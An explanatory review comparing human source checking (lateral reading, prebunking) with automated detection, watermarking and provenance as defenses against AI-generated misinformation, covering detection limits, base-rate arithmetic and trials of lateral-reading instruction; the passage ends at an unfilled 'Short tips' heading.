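# Human source checking and automated detection as defenses against AI-made misinformation

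## The two defenses and how they are measured

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the people who spread it know it is wrong. Generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) has made convincing falsehoods much cheaper to produce. In early March 2026, for instance, Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared a fake video of missiles bringing down buildings in Tel Aviv. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) reports that it was one of hundreds of AI-made clips that spread on X during the conflict with Iran.

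Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that an AI system has made or substantially altered, whether or not what it conveys is true. Synthetic misinformation is a false or misleading claim that synthetic content conveys.

There are two main ways to defend people against AI-made misinformation. Teachers, fact-checkers and platforms can train readers to check where a claim comes from, or warn them in advance about the tricks manipulators use. A platform or newsroom can also run software that estimates whether AI made an item. The two defenses serve different purposes, although people often treat them as rival solutions to one problem.

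### Made by AI, or false?

A detector is software that estimates from an item itself whether it is synthetic. Its question is "Did AI make this?" Source checking means judging a claim by who stands behind it and what independent sources report, whatever the item looks like. Its question is "Is this true, and who says so?" Either answer can be yes while the other is no, so there are four kinds of items:

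| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Authentic item** | A resident photographs a flooded street and posts the picture with the right place and date | Someone reposts a photograph of an old flood as if it showed today's |
| **Synthetic item** | A neighbor posts a chatbot's accurate summary of the official evacuation order | An AI-made photograph shows a bridge collapse that never happened |

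A perfect detector would separate the rows. It would flag the chatbot's accurate summary and the imaginary bridge collapse, and pass the recycled flood photograph because a camera took it. Perfect source checking would separate the columns, flagging the bridge collapse and the recycled photograph but passing the summary. Both defenses would pass the resident's photograph, so they would disagree only about the summary and the recycled photograph.

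The disagreement has practical consequences. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026), a study of detectors on disaster posts, points out that a genuine victim may use a language model to correct or translate a message. An emergency service that discards whatever a detector flags may discard that call for help. A "human-written" verdict also doesn't show that a post is true. *Fact or Fake?* (2026) found that adding image detectors' verdicts to a fact-checking system made it less accurate. In one case, the system let a false claim through after the detector had rated the picture real, which is the recycled-photograph problem.

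Readers also score differently on origin and truth. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged both the origin and the truth of texts. With false AI-written texts, they got the origin right 58.6% of the time and the truth 75.1% of the time. With true AI-written texts, the figures were 44.6% and 65.8%, so their judgments of origin were worse than chance. The texts came from models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and the origin of text from newer models is probably even harder to guess.

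Anyone who labels content has to choose between telling viewers how an item was made and keeping them from being misled. *Labeling AI-Generated Content* distinguishes these two goals, and Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compare labels of each type in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. If the goals are confused, readers may come to take "AI-generated" to mean "false", a conflation that *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) criticizes at length.

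Software can check sources, and people can try to detect AI-made images by looking for odd hands and strange shadows. In *EviScene*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a software agent that runs web and reverse-image searches and then rules on whether the situation in a picture has factual support. They tested it on 1,527 images held back from a larger collection of photographs and AI-made pictures. Whether an image counts as "supported" doesn't depend on how it was made.

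### The tools

Lateral reading is the form of source checking in which a reader leaves a page and searches for what others say about its source. The term comes from *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017), a study of how 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluated live websites. Historians and students were often misled by features that any site owner can fake, such as an official look. The fact-checkers left unfamiliar sites, opened new browser tabs and looked up who was behind them. The reason to look elsewhere, as Whatcom Community College's *Read Laterally* explains, is that an untrustworthy site probably gives an untrustworthy account of itself, and even a good site will describe itself favorably.

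Prebunking means warning people about a manipulation technique or a likely falsehood before they encounter it, while debunking corrects a falsehood afterwards. The best-known form of prebunking is inoculation, named after vaccines because people build up resistance by meeting a weakened dose of the trick. *False and Misleading Information* (Baird, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review for the UK's Government Office for Science, describes two ingredients: an alert that someone may try to mislead you and a counter-argument delivered in advance. The browser game *Bad News* applies this in about 15 minutes of play, in which the player poses as a fake-news producer and practices six techniques, including impersonation and emotional language. Prebunking fits the grid above only loosely, because an honest charity may use emotional language and a calm text that looks well sourced may be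 false.

Some developers train a detector on examples labeled human or AI. Others, without this training, measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since machine-written text tends to follow the statistical patterns of such models. Both methods produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as "synthetic". Their main advantage is that they need no help from the company that made the generator, but they depend on flaws or regularities that the company has good reason to remove.

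A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator puts into its output and that a matching tool can read. Google's SynthID, for example, marks media from Google's own AI tools. Because the signal is deliberate, the matching tool can calculate how likely a match would be in content without the watermark, and its designers can often guarantee a low rate of false alarms. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that ordinary detectors rarely allow such a guarantee, since they rely on cues that may also appear by chance in human work. However, watermarks reveal only content from generators whose makers take part, and editing or paraphrasing can weaken them.

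A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, about how the file was made and edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes its "Content Credentials" as a secure way for creators to show who made an item and what has happened to it since. Such a record can support an authentic photograph as well as expose a synthetic one. It cannot prove that the event happened as shown, and a missing record proves very little, since witnesses in a war zone use ordinary phones. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) makes both points about evidence before the International Criminal Court.

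Seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised in 2023 to develop watermarks or provenance measures for AI-made audio and visual content. Someone who wants to deceive can use an open-source generator that adds neither. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) concludes that detection after the fact is the only technical defense left for that material. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) similarly treats detectors as an additional line of defense behind provenance records and watermarks.

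### Counting catches and false alarms

Suppose a person looks at 200 items, 100 authentic and 100 synthetic, and marks each "real" or "fake". For simplicity, suppose also that every authentic item makes a true claim and every synthetic one a false claim, so we can use one set of answers for both questions. The table shows this invented judge's results on a normal day, after a frightening warning about AI fakes, and, in an alternative case, after training that worked.

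| | Normal day | After the warning | After good training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic items marked "fake" | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Authentic items marked "fake" | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| True claims believed | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| False claims believed | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Discernment | 40 points | 40 points | 60 points |
| Correct answers out of 200 | 140 | 140 | 160 |

Sensitivity is the share of synthetic items that the judge flags, which is 60% on the normal day. The false-positive rate is the share of authentic items that the judge flags, which is 20%. Discernment is belief in true claims minus belief in false ones, which is 80 minus 40, or 40 points.

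After the warning, the judge catches 20 more fakes, which would look like a success in a study that showed people only fakes. But the judge also rejects 20 more authentic items, and both discernment and the number of correct answers stay the same. The warning changed the judge's response bias, the general tendency to answer "fake" or "real" regardless of the item. There were 100 fake items, and the judge called 80 items fake on the normal day and 120 after the warning. The training column shows real improvement.

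Psychologists formalize this with signal detection theory, which assumes that a judge feels some amount of suspicion about each item and answers "fake" when it passes a cutoff. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, d′ = z(H) − z(FA) for the ability to tell fake items from real ones and c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)] for the position of the cutoff. H is the sensitivity, FA is the false-positive rate, and z converts a proportion into a distance on the bell curve. Many psychologists also call d′ "sensitivity", which can cause confusion. For the normal day, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is 1.09 and c is 0.29, a lean toward "real". After the warning, d′ is still 1.09 but c is −0.29, an equal lean toward "fake". Good training would have raised d′ to 1.68.

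The simple gap and d′ do not always agree. If the judge becomes suspicious enough to flag 94 synthetic and 67 authentic items, the gap shrinks to 27 points, but d′ barely changes, at 1.11. Rating scales make the problem worse because people can use the same scale differently. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, compare this to essay marking. When Higham moved from Canada, where the average mark was about 70%, to Britain, where it is about 62%, he had to lower his marks even though he thought no less of the essays. In their model, three groups with the same ability to tell true from false news used a seven-point scale differently, and the difference between their average ratings of true and false items was 1.0, 1.2 and 2.2.

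Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game. They concluded that, where the true and false items were comparable, players had mostly become more inclined to answer "false" to everything. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, applied signal detection to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that inoculation improved discernment without adding response bias. Both teams tried to separate the ability to tell true from false from a general tendency to answer "false", so the choice of measure cannot fully explain their disagreement.

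Response bias can also depend on whose side a claim favors. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) call this myside bias, meaning that a person demands less evidence for claims they find congenial. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, and they were somewhat better at rejecting false items than at accepting true ones. Fact-checkers had already rated these news items, and the result may not carry over to polished synthetic content. Still, it suggests that a defense which only adds suspicion would strengthen people's existing tendency to err toward disbelief.

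Software also has response bias. In *Represented but misread* (2026), researchers asked language models whether texts were written by humans or AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% were AI-written. The higher figure shifted the cutoff toward answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, while d′ changed little and in no consistent direction. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever figure it was given.

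A detector's user can set the cutoff anywhere, so researchers often summarize its performance with AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random synthetic item higher than a random authentic one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. If the invented judge's suspicions follow the bell curves that d′ assumes, the judge's AUROC is about 78% both before and after the warning. But if the judge may wrongly flag only 1 authentic item in 100, the judge catches only about 11 of every 100 fakes. A detector with a good AUROC can therefore be useless at the cutoff a newsroom or a court would need, so its sensitivity at a low false-positive rate is also worth checking. Zhou and Zhan report both measures.

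The example is also artificial in that half of the items are synthetic. In ordinary use, prevalence, the share of examined items that are synthetic, is usually far lower, and when fakes are rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Those false alarms are harmful because they increase the liar's dividend, the advantage that someone gains by dismissing authentic evidence as AI-made.

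A comparison of the two defenses needs to cover which of them scales, since a detector can scan millions of posts while lateral reading takes a person's time for each claim. It also needs to cover where they complement each other, for instance whether a detector's flags can help busy fact-checkers choose what to check, and how relying on either one can fail. Every detector may pass a recycled photograph, and readers may become so wary of fakes that they disbelieve true reports.

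## What theory says about the limits of each defense

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 images, 2% of them synthetic, with a detector that has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. The detector flags 18,000 of the 20,000 synthetic images, but it also flags 49,000 of the 980,000 authentic ones. Only 27% of the 67,000 flagged images are synthetic, even though the detector classifies about 95% of all the images correctly.

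Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, give the general formula. If π is the prevalence, TPR the sensitivity and FPR the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

The table applies the formula to detectors with a sensitivity of 90%.

| False-positive rate | 1% of images synthetic | 2% synthetic | 20% synthetic | 50% synthetic |
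|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% of flags right | 27% | 82% | 95% |
| 1% | 48% | 65% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 95% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

On a test set where half the images are synthetic, 95% of flags from the platform's detector (first row) would be right, which is why results on balanced test sets are a poor guide to ordinary use. The same arithmetic applies to a score such as "98% AI-generated". Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that nobody can turn such a score into the probability that AI wrote a text without assuming how common AI-written texts are.

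*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applied the formula to two image detectors tested in the paper. At a prevalence of 1%, 57% of one detector's flags would be right. The other, which combined several detectors, had a false-positive rate about nine times as high, so only 13% of its flags would be right.

A platform can do much better by acting only when two detectors agree, provided their errors are independent. Two such detectors, each as accurate as the one in the example, would both wrongly flag an authentic image only 0.25% of the time and would both catch 81% of the synthetic ones. The platform would then make 16,200 correct flags and 2,450 false ones, so 87% of its flags would be right. Some detectors do err this way. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), researchers ran two text detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when capable language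 models did not yet exist. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of these pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Jia and colleagues warn, however, that two signals that look independent may still fail together, for example after someone passes an image through another generator.

Suppose the platform has a perfect detector, and that 30% of the synthetic images and 3% of the authentic ones carry false claims. Synthetic images then carry 6,000 false claims, and authentic ones, such as old photographs with new captions, carry 29,400. The detector finds 6,000 of the 35,400 false claims, or about 17%. It also flags 14,000 synthetic images that carry no false claims.

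The result depends heavily on these assumed percentages. If 20% of the images were synthetic and nothing else changed, the perfect detector would find 60,000 of 84,000 false claims, or 71%. Detection becomes more useful against misinformation as synthetic content spreads, because a larger share of the flags are correct and a larger share of the false claims are synthetic.

### The overlap between human and machine output

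So far the detector's error rates have been assumptions, but there is also a limit on how good they can get. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives such a limit from total variation distance, or TV. Any set of texts, such as all those without a spelling mistake, contains some share of machine output and some share of human output. TV is the largest gap between these two shares for any set. It is 0 if people and machines produce the same texts equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

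The texts that a detector flags are also a set, so its sensitivity can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.3, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts cannot catch more than 31% of machine texts. Averaging this ceiling over all possible false-positive rates gives the bound

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For TV = 0.3, the bound is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.045, so no detector can have an AUROC above 75.5%. An AUROC of 90% requires a TV of at least 0.55. The bound covers every possible detector and any two sources, so it applies to images too.

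With a TV of 0.3 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the best possible detector would give the platform 6,200 correct flags and 9,800 false ones. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* that when the TV is zero, no detector can be more accurate than always guessing the more common class. On the platform, calling every image authentic would be right 98% of the time. That rule would be more accurate than the detector at the start of this section, even though it would catch no fakes.

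The bound is a theorem, but the pessimistic conclusion people often draw from it also assumes that TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues call this assumption intuitive but hard to check, because nobody can measure TV directly over all possible texts. As evidence, they found that larger neural networks came closer to copying a small artificial language, and that larger versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, came closer to human web text once the whole vocabulary was sorted into five groups. Both tests are very simplified.

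There is also evidence against the assumption. After a model has learned from raw text, developers train it further to follow instructions and behave well, which may move its writing away from people's. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained on the output of eight variants of a model. It was 97.33% accurate on the raw version and more accurate on the further-trained ones, reaching 100% on some. On a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, 97% accuracy is possible only if TV is at least 0.94, so TV was large for those texts. It might be much smaller for a model trained to imitate a particular group of people.

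### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a small total variation distance (TV) makes detection harder but not impossible. For example, a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time have a TV of 0.1 for a single toss, so guessing the coin from one toss is little better than chance. After 400 tosses, the fair coin will show about 200 heads and the biased one about 240, so a cutoff of 220 heads will identify the right coin about 98% of the time.

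As long as human and machine writing differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of human and machine sentences approaches 1 as the collections grow, which makes them easier to tell apart. Chakraborty and colleagues showed that the number of samples required grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so a difference one third as large requires about nine times as much text. In one of their experiments, giving a simple detector two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%.

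The two results are compatible, as Schnell notes. The bound applies to whatever the detector examines, and a hundred posts taken together have a larger TV than one post. What decides between the optimistic and the pessimistic reading is the situation:

- The checker must be able to get more text from the same source. Chakraborty and colleagues' own example is a suspected bot account, which has many posts. Someone checking a single anonymous post has nothing to add to it.
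- The samples must add new information. Sentences on the same topic resemble each other, and in a second theorem Chakraborty and colleagues showed that such dependence raises the number required.
- All the samples must really come from the same kind of writer. An account whose owner writes half the posts and generates the rest breaks this assumption.
- The difference must survive editing. In the same paper, detection performance fell by about 15% after software had paraphrased the machine text, though longer texts still helped.

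Many social media posts are too short for a detector to classify reliably. The survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) suggests joining separate posts by one author, which improves detection even if the combined text makes no sense. This could help a platform find networks of automated accounts, but it would do little against a new account that posts one fake photograph.

### What later theory has added

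Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out how a detector's fixed cutoff performs as texts get shorter. Many detectors average a score over tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models work with. Short texts have noisier averages, just as ten coin tosses stray further from 50% heads than a thousand do. If the average human score stays the same, a cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of human texts at one length will flag 5% at half that length and 12% at a quarter.

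Janga and Zhan tested three detectors. For one, a cutoff set for 5% false positives at 200 tokens gave 29% at 10 tokens. For the other two, human scores fell as texts got shorter, so false positives became rarer but the detectors lost much of their ability to catch machine text. Janga and Zhan recommend a separate cutoff for each length, and no verdict when the text is too short to support one. They also estimated that one detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine-written texts at a 5% false-positive rate, far longer than most posts.

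Sadasivan and colleagues and Chakraborty and colleagues both treat human writing as a single source. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, drops that assumption because a university doesn't know how each student normally writes. Suppose 10% of students write so much like a machine that TV is only 0.05 for them. A detector that catches 80% of machine texts must then wrongly flag at least 75% of these students' texts, which is 7.5% of all student texts. If the university insists that no student face a false-positive rate above 1%, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine texts. Better engineering cannot change these limits, and they would hold even if AI models stopped improving today. Garland says the shares are invented for illustration, because nobody has measured how many people write like this. The argument applies directly to platforms, whose users are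 more varied than any student body.

For images, *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (Yao, 2026) adds an opponent who edits a fake before anyone checks it. Yao measured the total variation distance (TV) between real photographs and the closest version of the fakes that a given set of edits can produce. This TV is exactly the largest advantage that any checker working from pixels alone can guarantee. If it is 0.1, a checker that accepts 95% of real photographs must also accept at least 85% of the best-edited fakes. The limit depends on which edits the opponent may make, so a detector may do well against cropping but fail against someone who redraws the whole image.

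Image size affects detection much as text length does. Aczel and colleagues trained image generators at three resolutions, and their detectors performed worst on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and very well at 128 by 128, because the generators made more visible mistakes in larger pictures. A fake that has been shrunk and compressed several times may have lost many of these traces.

### How a watermark changes the problem

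The bound depends on TV, and a company that runs a generator can make TV larger on purpose. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a well-known way of doing this for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next. The watermark adds three operations:

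1. A secret function turns the last few tokens into a random number.
2. That number sorts the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The lists are different at almost every step.
3. The generator adds a small bonus to the scores of the green tokens and then picks the next token as usual.

A stricter version forbids red tokens completely. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) explains both versions. The strict one can block the only word that fits, such as "Council" after "the United Nations Security". The version with a bonus still lets the model write "Council", but such predictable passages carry little or no watermark.

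To test a text, the checker needs the secret function but not the language model. The checker rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are green. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the test statistic

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T),

where G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the text has 100 tokens. Someone who knows nothing of the lists will hit about 25 green tokens, give or take 4. If the text has 50, z is 5.8. By the bell curve, chance alone gives a z above 5 in about three texts in ten million. In one set-up, Kirchenbauer and colleagues got an average z above 5 from as few as 35 tokens.

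Google's SynthID-Text, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, uses the random number differently. The generator draws from the model's own probabilities, but the random number steers which token it draws. A scoring function later tests for the connection between the random numbers and the tokens. Image watermarks hide a pattern in the finished picture or in the random noise a generator starts from.

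Watermarking is consistent with the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues. They note that the total variation distance (TV) between watermarked and human text can be high, so the bound can be close to 100%. Schnell describes this as changing the experiment. The arithmetic of the test fixes the false-positive rate, so Garland's problem of varied writers also mostly disappears. However, attackers can still remove or forge a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues removed one by having software paraphrase the text several times, and they learned enough about the green lists from repeated queries to write text that falsely tested positive.

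The more basic limit is coverage. Suppose 20% of images are synthetic and half of those carry a watermark that the checker can read. Of every 100 images, 10 are synthetic and marked, 10 are synthetic and unmarked, and 80 are authentic and unmarked. A missing watermark is therefore only weak evidence of authenticity, because it lowers the probability that an image is synthetic from 20% to 11% (10 of 90). If 90% of synthetic images carried a watermark, that probability would fall to 2.4%.

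The synthetic share of images without a readable watermark can also exceed 11%. If editing and reposting destroy a fifth of the watermarks, it rises to 13% (12 of 92 images). Deceivers can avoid generators that add watermarks, so probably well under half of the images made to mislead are marked. Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that watermarking prevents misuse only if all the major generators apply it.

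Coverage also depends on who can run the check. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) reported in *SynthID-Image* that Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames, but only selected testers could use the checking service at that time.

### When source checking can work

The limits on detectors come from what the file contains. Schnell compares a detector with the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who tries to tell a machine from a person by asking questions. The interrogator can choose each question after seeing the last answer, but a detector gets a finished text and can't ask questions. A reader who leaves a page to search is closer to the interrogator, because each search brings in new evidence and can follow up on the one before.

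This is why source checking doesn't depend on how realistic a fake is. To see what it does depend on, suppose a reader sees 1,000 alarming local claims, such as a video of a collapsed bridge, and 100 of them are true. The reader searches for each one and checks whether an apparently independent source confirms it.

| When the reader searches | True claims confirmed (of 100) | False claims confirmed (of 900) | Confirmed claims that are true | Unconfirmed claims that are true |
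|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day later | 90 | 18 | 83% | 1% |
| Five minutes after the post | 5 | 1 | 83% | 10% |
| A day later, with planted pages | 90 | 450 | 17% | 2% |

The results in the table don't depend on how realistic a fake looks, as long as the confirming sources did some checking of their own. But if an outlet runs a video because it looks real, a better fake will fool both the outlet and the readers who trust it.

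The second row shows the first way source checking must fail. A few minutes after an event, almost nobody has reported it, so finding no coverage leaves the probability that the claim is true at about 10%, where it started. A reader who takes the lack of coverage as proof of a fake will reject nearly all the true claims too. The evidence from source checking usually improves with time, but waiting doesn't help with events that no reporter ever covers, such as a flooded street in a small town. A detector can answer immediately, and its evidence is strongest at the start, before copying and compression degrade the file.

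Copied sources cause the second kind of failure. Suppose an outlet of middling quality carries 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If five such outlets check a story separately and all carry it, the claim is true 99% of the time. If four of them copied the first, their agreement adds no evidence, and the claim is true only 31% of the time. The two cases can look identical to a reader. The problem resembles that of the dependent sentences in Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem. Jia and colleagues argue that agreement between technical signals likewise helps only if people know what the signals share. People running coordinated campaigns create false agreement deliberately, using many accounts or sites that seem unrelated.

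In the third row, the same people have filled the search results with pages that support half of the false claims. A reader who checks sources correctly still ends up worse informed, because a claim that the results confirm is now more likely to be false than true. Generative AI makes such pages easy to produce, so it can weaken source checking without making any single fake more convincing. The fact-checkers whom Wineburg and McGrew watched used a partial defense, looking up who was behind a site before believing it. Planted pages fool a reader who counts results much more easily than one who goes straight to an outlet with a known record, but the outlet can help only if it has looked into the claim.

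## Randomized trials of source checking

### How fact-checkers read

*Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility of information online* (Stanford News, 2017) describes two of the tasks that Wineburg and McGrew gave fact-checkers, historians and students on the live web. In one, participants judged what two groups of pediatricians had published about bullying. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional organization of pediatricians. The American College of Pediatricians is a much smaller advocacy group that calls homosexuality a harmful lifestyle choice. The fact-checkers easily identified the College's position. The historians mostly thought both sites reliable, and the students overwhelmingly judged the College's site the more reliable. In the other task, participants had to find out who had paid the legal fees of students who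 sued California over teacher tenure. A Silicon Valley entrepreneur had paid them, and the fact-checkers again did best.

Some historians and students left the page, but many of them searched poorly, clicking on whatever ranked high or searching for a phrase without quotation marks. The fact-checkers read through the results before choosing one, a habit Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint.

This study had only 45 participants and compared people whose jobs had already trained them differently. It describes what skilled checkers do, but it cannot show that teaching those habits to others works.

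The lesson plans in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021), a trial in high schools, break the method into steps. One lesson uses the website of the Against Malaria Foundation. The teacher first stays on the page and points out its features: a dot-com address, a plain design, short bullet points and bright red tabs asking for money. A student might take any of these as a bad sign, but none of them reveals who runs the site. The students then read laterally:

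1. They leave the site without trying to judge its contents and open a new tab.
2. They search for the organization's name to see what others say about it.
3. They choose among the results. The Wikipedia article leads them to profiles in *The Atlantic* and *Vox*, and GiveWell, an American organization that evaluates charities, rates the foundation as highly cost-effective.
4. They work out who is behind the site, what that group wants and how much it knows about malaria.
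5. They ask how they know that the sources they used are trustworthy, and only then decide how far to trust the site on this topic.

Here, leaving the page made an unimpressive site more credible, but it can also make an impressive site less credible. The International Life Sciences Institute has a dot-org address and describes itself as a nonprofit that provides science to improve health. Large food companies fund it, and according to Education Week (2023), reading its own site would not reveal that the candy maker Mars cut ties with it over "advocacy-led studies".

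### Trials in schools and colleges

Wineburg and colleagues tested six such lessons, each about an hour long, in a compulsory government course in an urban school district. Over three months, 271 students took the lessons, and 228 students in other classes took the usual course. An earlier pilot with 441 students had led the researchers to teach fewer strategies and spend more time on lateral reading. The students who took the lessons improved significantly more than the others. Andrews (2022), in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, reported that their scores on a test with dubious websites doubled, but only to half of the possible points.

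Part of that gain could be response bias. Several tasks presented something that deserved distrust, such as a climate website sponsored by fossil-fuel companies or an anonymous photograph said to show the effects of the Syrian war. Students could have done better on these just by becoming more suspicious. Suspicion helps less with the tasks that asked students to choose between two sources, such as a well-sourced Wikipedia article and a student essay on a college website.

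Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, tested students on a fairer mix of items. Some were true but looked doubtful, such as a genuine photograph of beetles stuck to the roof of a dog's mouth, so students who distrusted everything would have lost points. Four instructors at a large public university each taught the same civics course with and without lessons on lateral reading. In all, 136 students got the lessons and 94 did not. The lessons took six class sessions and three homework assignments, and taught students to look for trusted coverage, trace a picture or story to its original and investigate the source.

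The table gives the share of students who, after the course, both read laterally and judged the item correctly.

| Type of item | Taught classes | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising photograph | 29% | 1% |
| Tweet or video from a group with a stake in the issue | 14% | 1% |
| Health article | 24% | 0% |
| Sensational news story | 44% | 1% |

The gain is large, but on every type of item most of the taught students still failed. The scoring also exaggerates the difference in judgment. Students explained in writing why they trusted or distrusted an item, and only those who described a search could get the top score. A student who correctly distrusted a cancer clinic's page about baking soda without looking anything up counted as a failure. The table therefore shows how many students used the method successfully, and the difference in correct answers was probably smaller.

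Before the course, the same students correctly answered 74% of the questions on a test of general media literacy, yet only 7% of them read laterally and reached the right conclusion on even one problem. They already knew that media messages can be biased, but they were not in the habit of checking sources.

Other studies, with weaker designs, found large changes in behavior. In a study by Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), 87 college students took four one-hour online modules, and the number who read laterally rose from 3 to 67. *The Case for a Lateral Reading Approach to Online Source Evaluation*, written for Canadian Teacher Magazine by the people behind a seven-hour Canadian program called CTRL-F, reports that the share of students who left the page rose from 11% to 59%. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, by Brodsky, Brooks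 and colleagues, covers 2,278 students in that program, but only 316 were in classes with a matched control group.

The biggest course, at Georgia State University, had the smallest gain. Its 3,488 students took 150 minutes of lessons spread over a semester, and their scores rose by 18%, according to the Digital Inquiry Group's *College students are bombarded by misinformation*. The researchers compared students' scores only with their own scores from the start of the semester, so some of the gain may come from taking a similar test twice or from the rest of the course.

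Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, pooled 64 controlled studies of lessons on judging sources, with 17,120 participants. The 14 studies of lateral reading had an average effect of 0.55 standard deviations, which would put the average taught person ahead of about 71% of untaught people. Across all the teaching methods, the effect was 0.51 on searching but only 0.29 on judging credibility, which would put the average taught person ahead of about 61% of untaught people. The larger effect on searching than on judging credibility fits the results of Brodsky and colleagues.

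There are three reasons to expect less than 0.55 from a new program:

- Results varied enormously. Fendt and colleagues estimate that the effect of a new lateral-reading study could fall anywhere between −0.34 and 1.44.
- Most studies took place in schools and universities, where attendance is compulsory or at least expected. In the few informal settings, the average effect of all methods was 0.31.
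- Researchers may have published their successes more often than their failures. Fendt and colleagues think this unlikely, and several of their checks support them. In one check, however, 51% of the published effects were statistically significant, while the method estimated that only 16% would be if researchers had reported every test they ran. A gap that wide usually means that some unsuccessful results are missing.

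### A national trial in Germany

Trials of lessons for students provide little evidence about adults, who make up most of the public. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (*Psychological Science*, July 2026) randomly assigned a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults in Germany to learn one of two strategies or to join a control group. The first strategy was lateral reading, which involves checking whether the source of a claim, such as a news outlet, is trustworthy. The second was searching online for evidence about the claim itself.

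Both strategies improved discernment slightly, and some of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. If the researchers split the sample evenly into three groups, the trial was large enough for a simple comparison between two groups to detect a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations. The gains that were not statistically significant were therefore probably below a tenth of a standard deviation, which is about a third of the average effect on credibility judgments that Fendt and colleagues found. A gain of 0.1 would put the average person taught a strategy ahead of about 54% of untaught people.

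Two weeks later, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the taught groups and the control group. Discernment had risen in all three groups, which suggests that the difference did not disappear because people forgot the lesson. The control group may have caught up because judging a set of news items once is good practice. The second set of items may also have been easier, or the less attentive participants may have dropped out. The trial provides no evidence that a single lesson has a lasting advantage over asking people to judge some news.

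The behavioral results were a little more encouraging and suggested that both taught groups searched for more information. Lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while claim searching raised trust in trustworthy ones. Both changes are improvements, but their value depends on what a person reads. Suppose 95 of every 100 articles in someone's feed come from trustworthy outlets. If claim searching leads that person to believe 5% more of those 95 articles, it corrects 4.75 judgments on average. If lateral reading leads the person to reject 5% more of the other five, it corrects 0.25. Lateral reading would be more useful for someone who mostly reads untrustworthy outlets.

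The trial found no evidence that either strategy backfired. In an exploratory analysis, supporters of populist radical-right parties had the lowest discernment before the lesson, so they had the most to gain from it.

### Short tips

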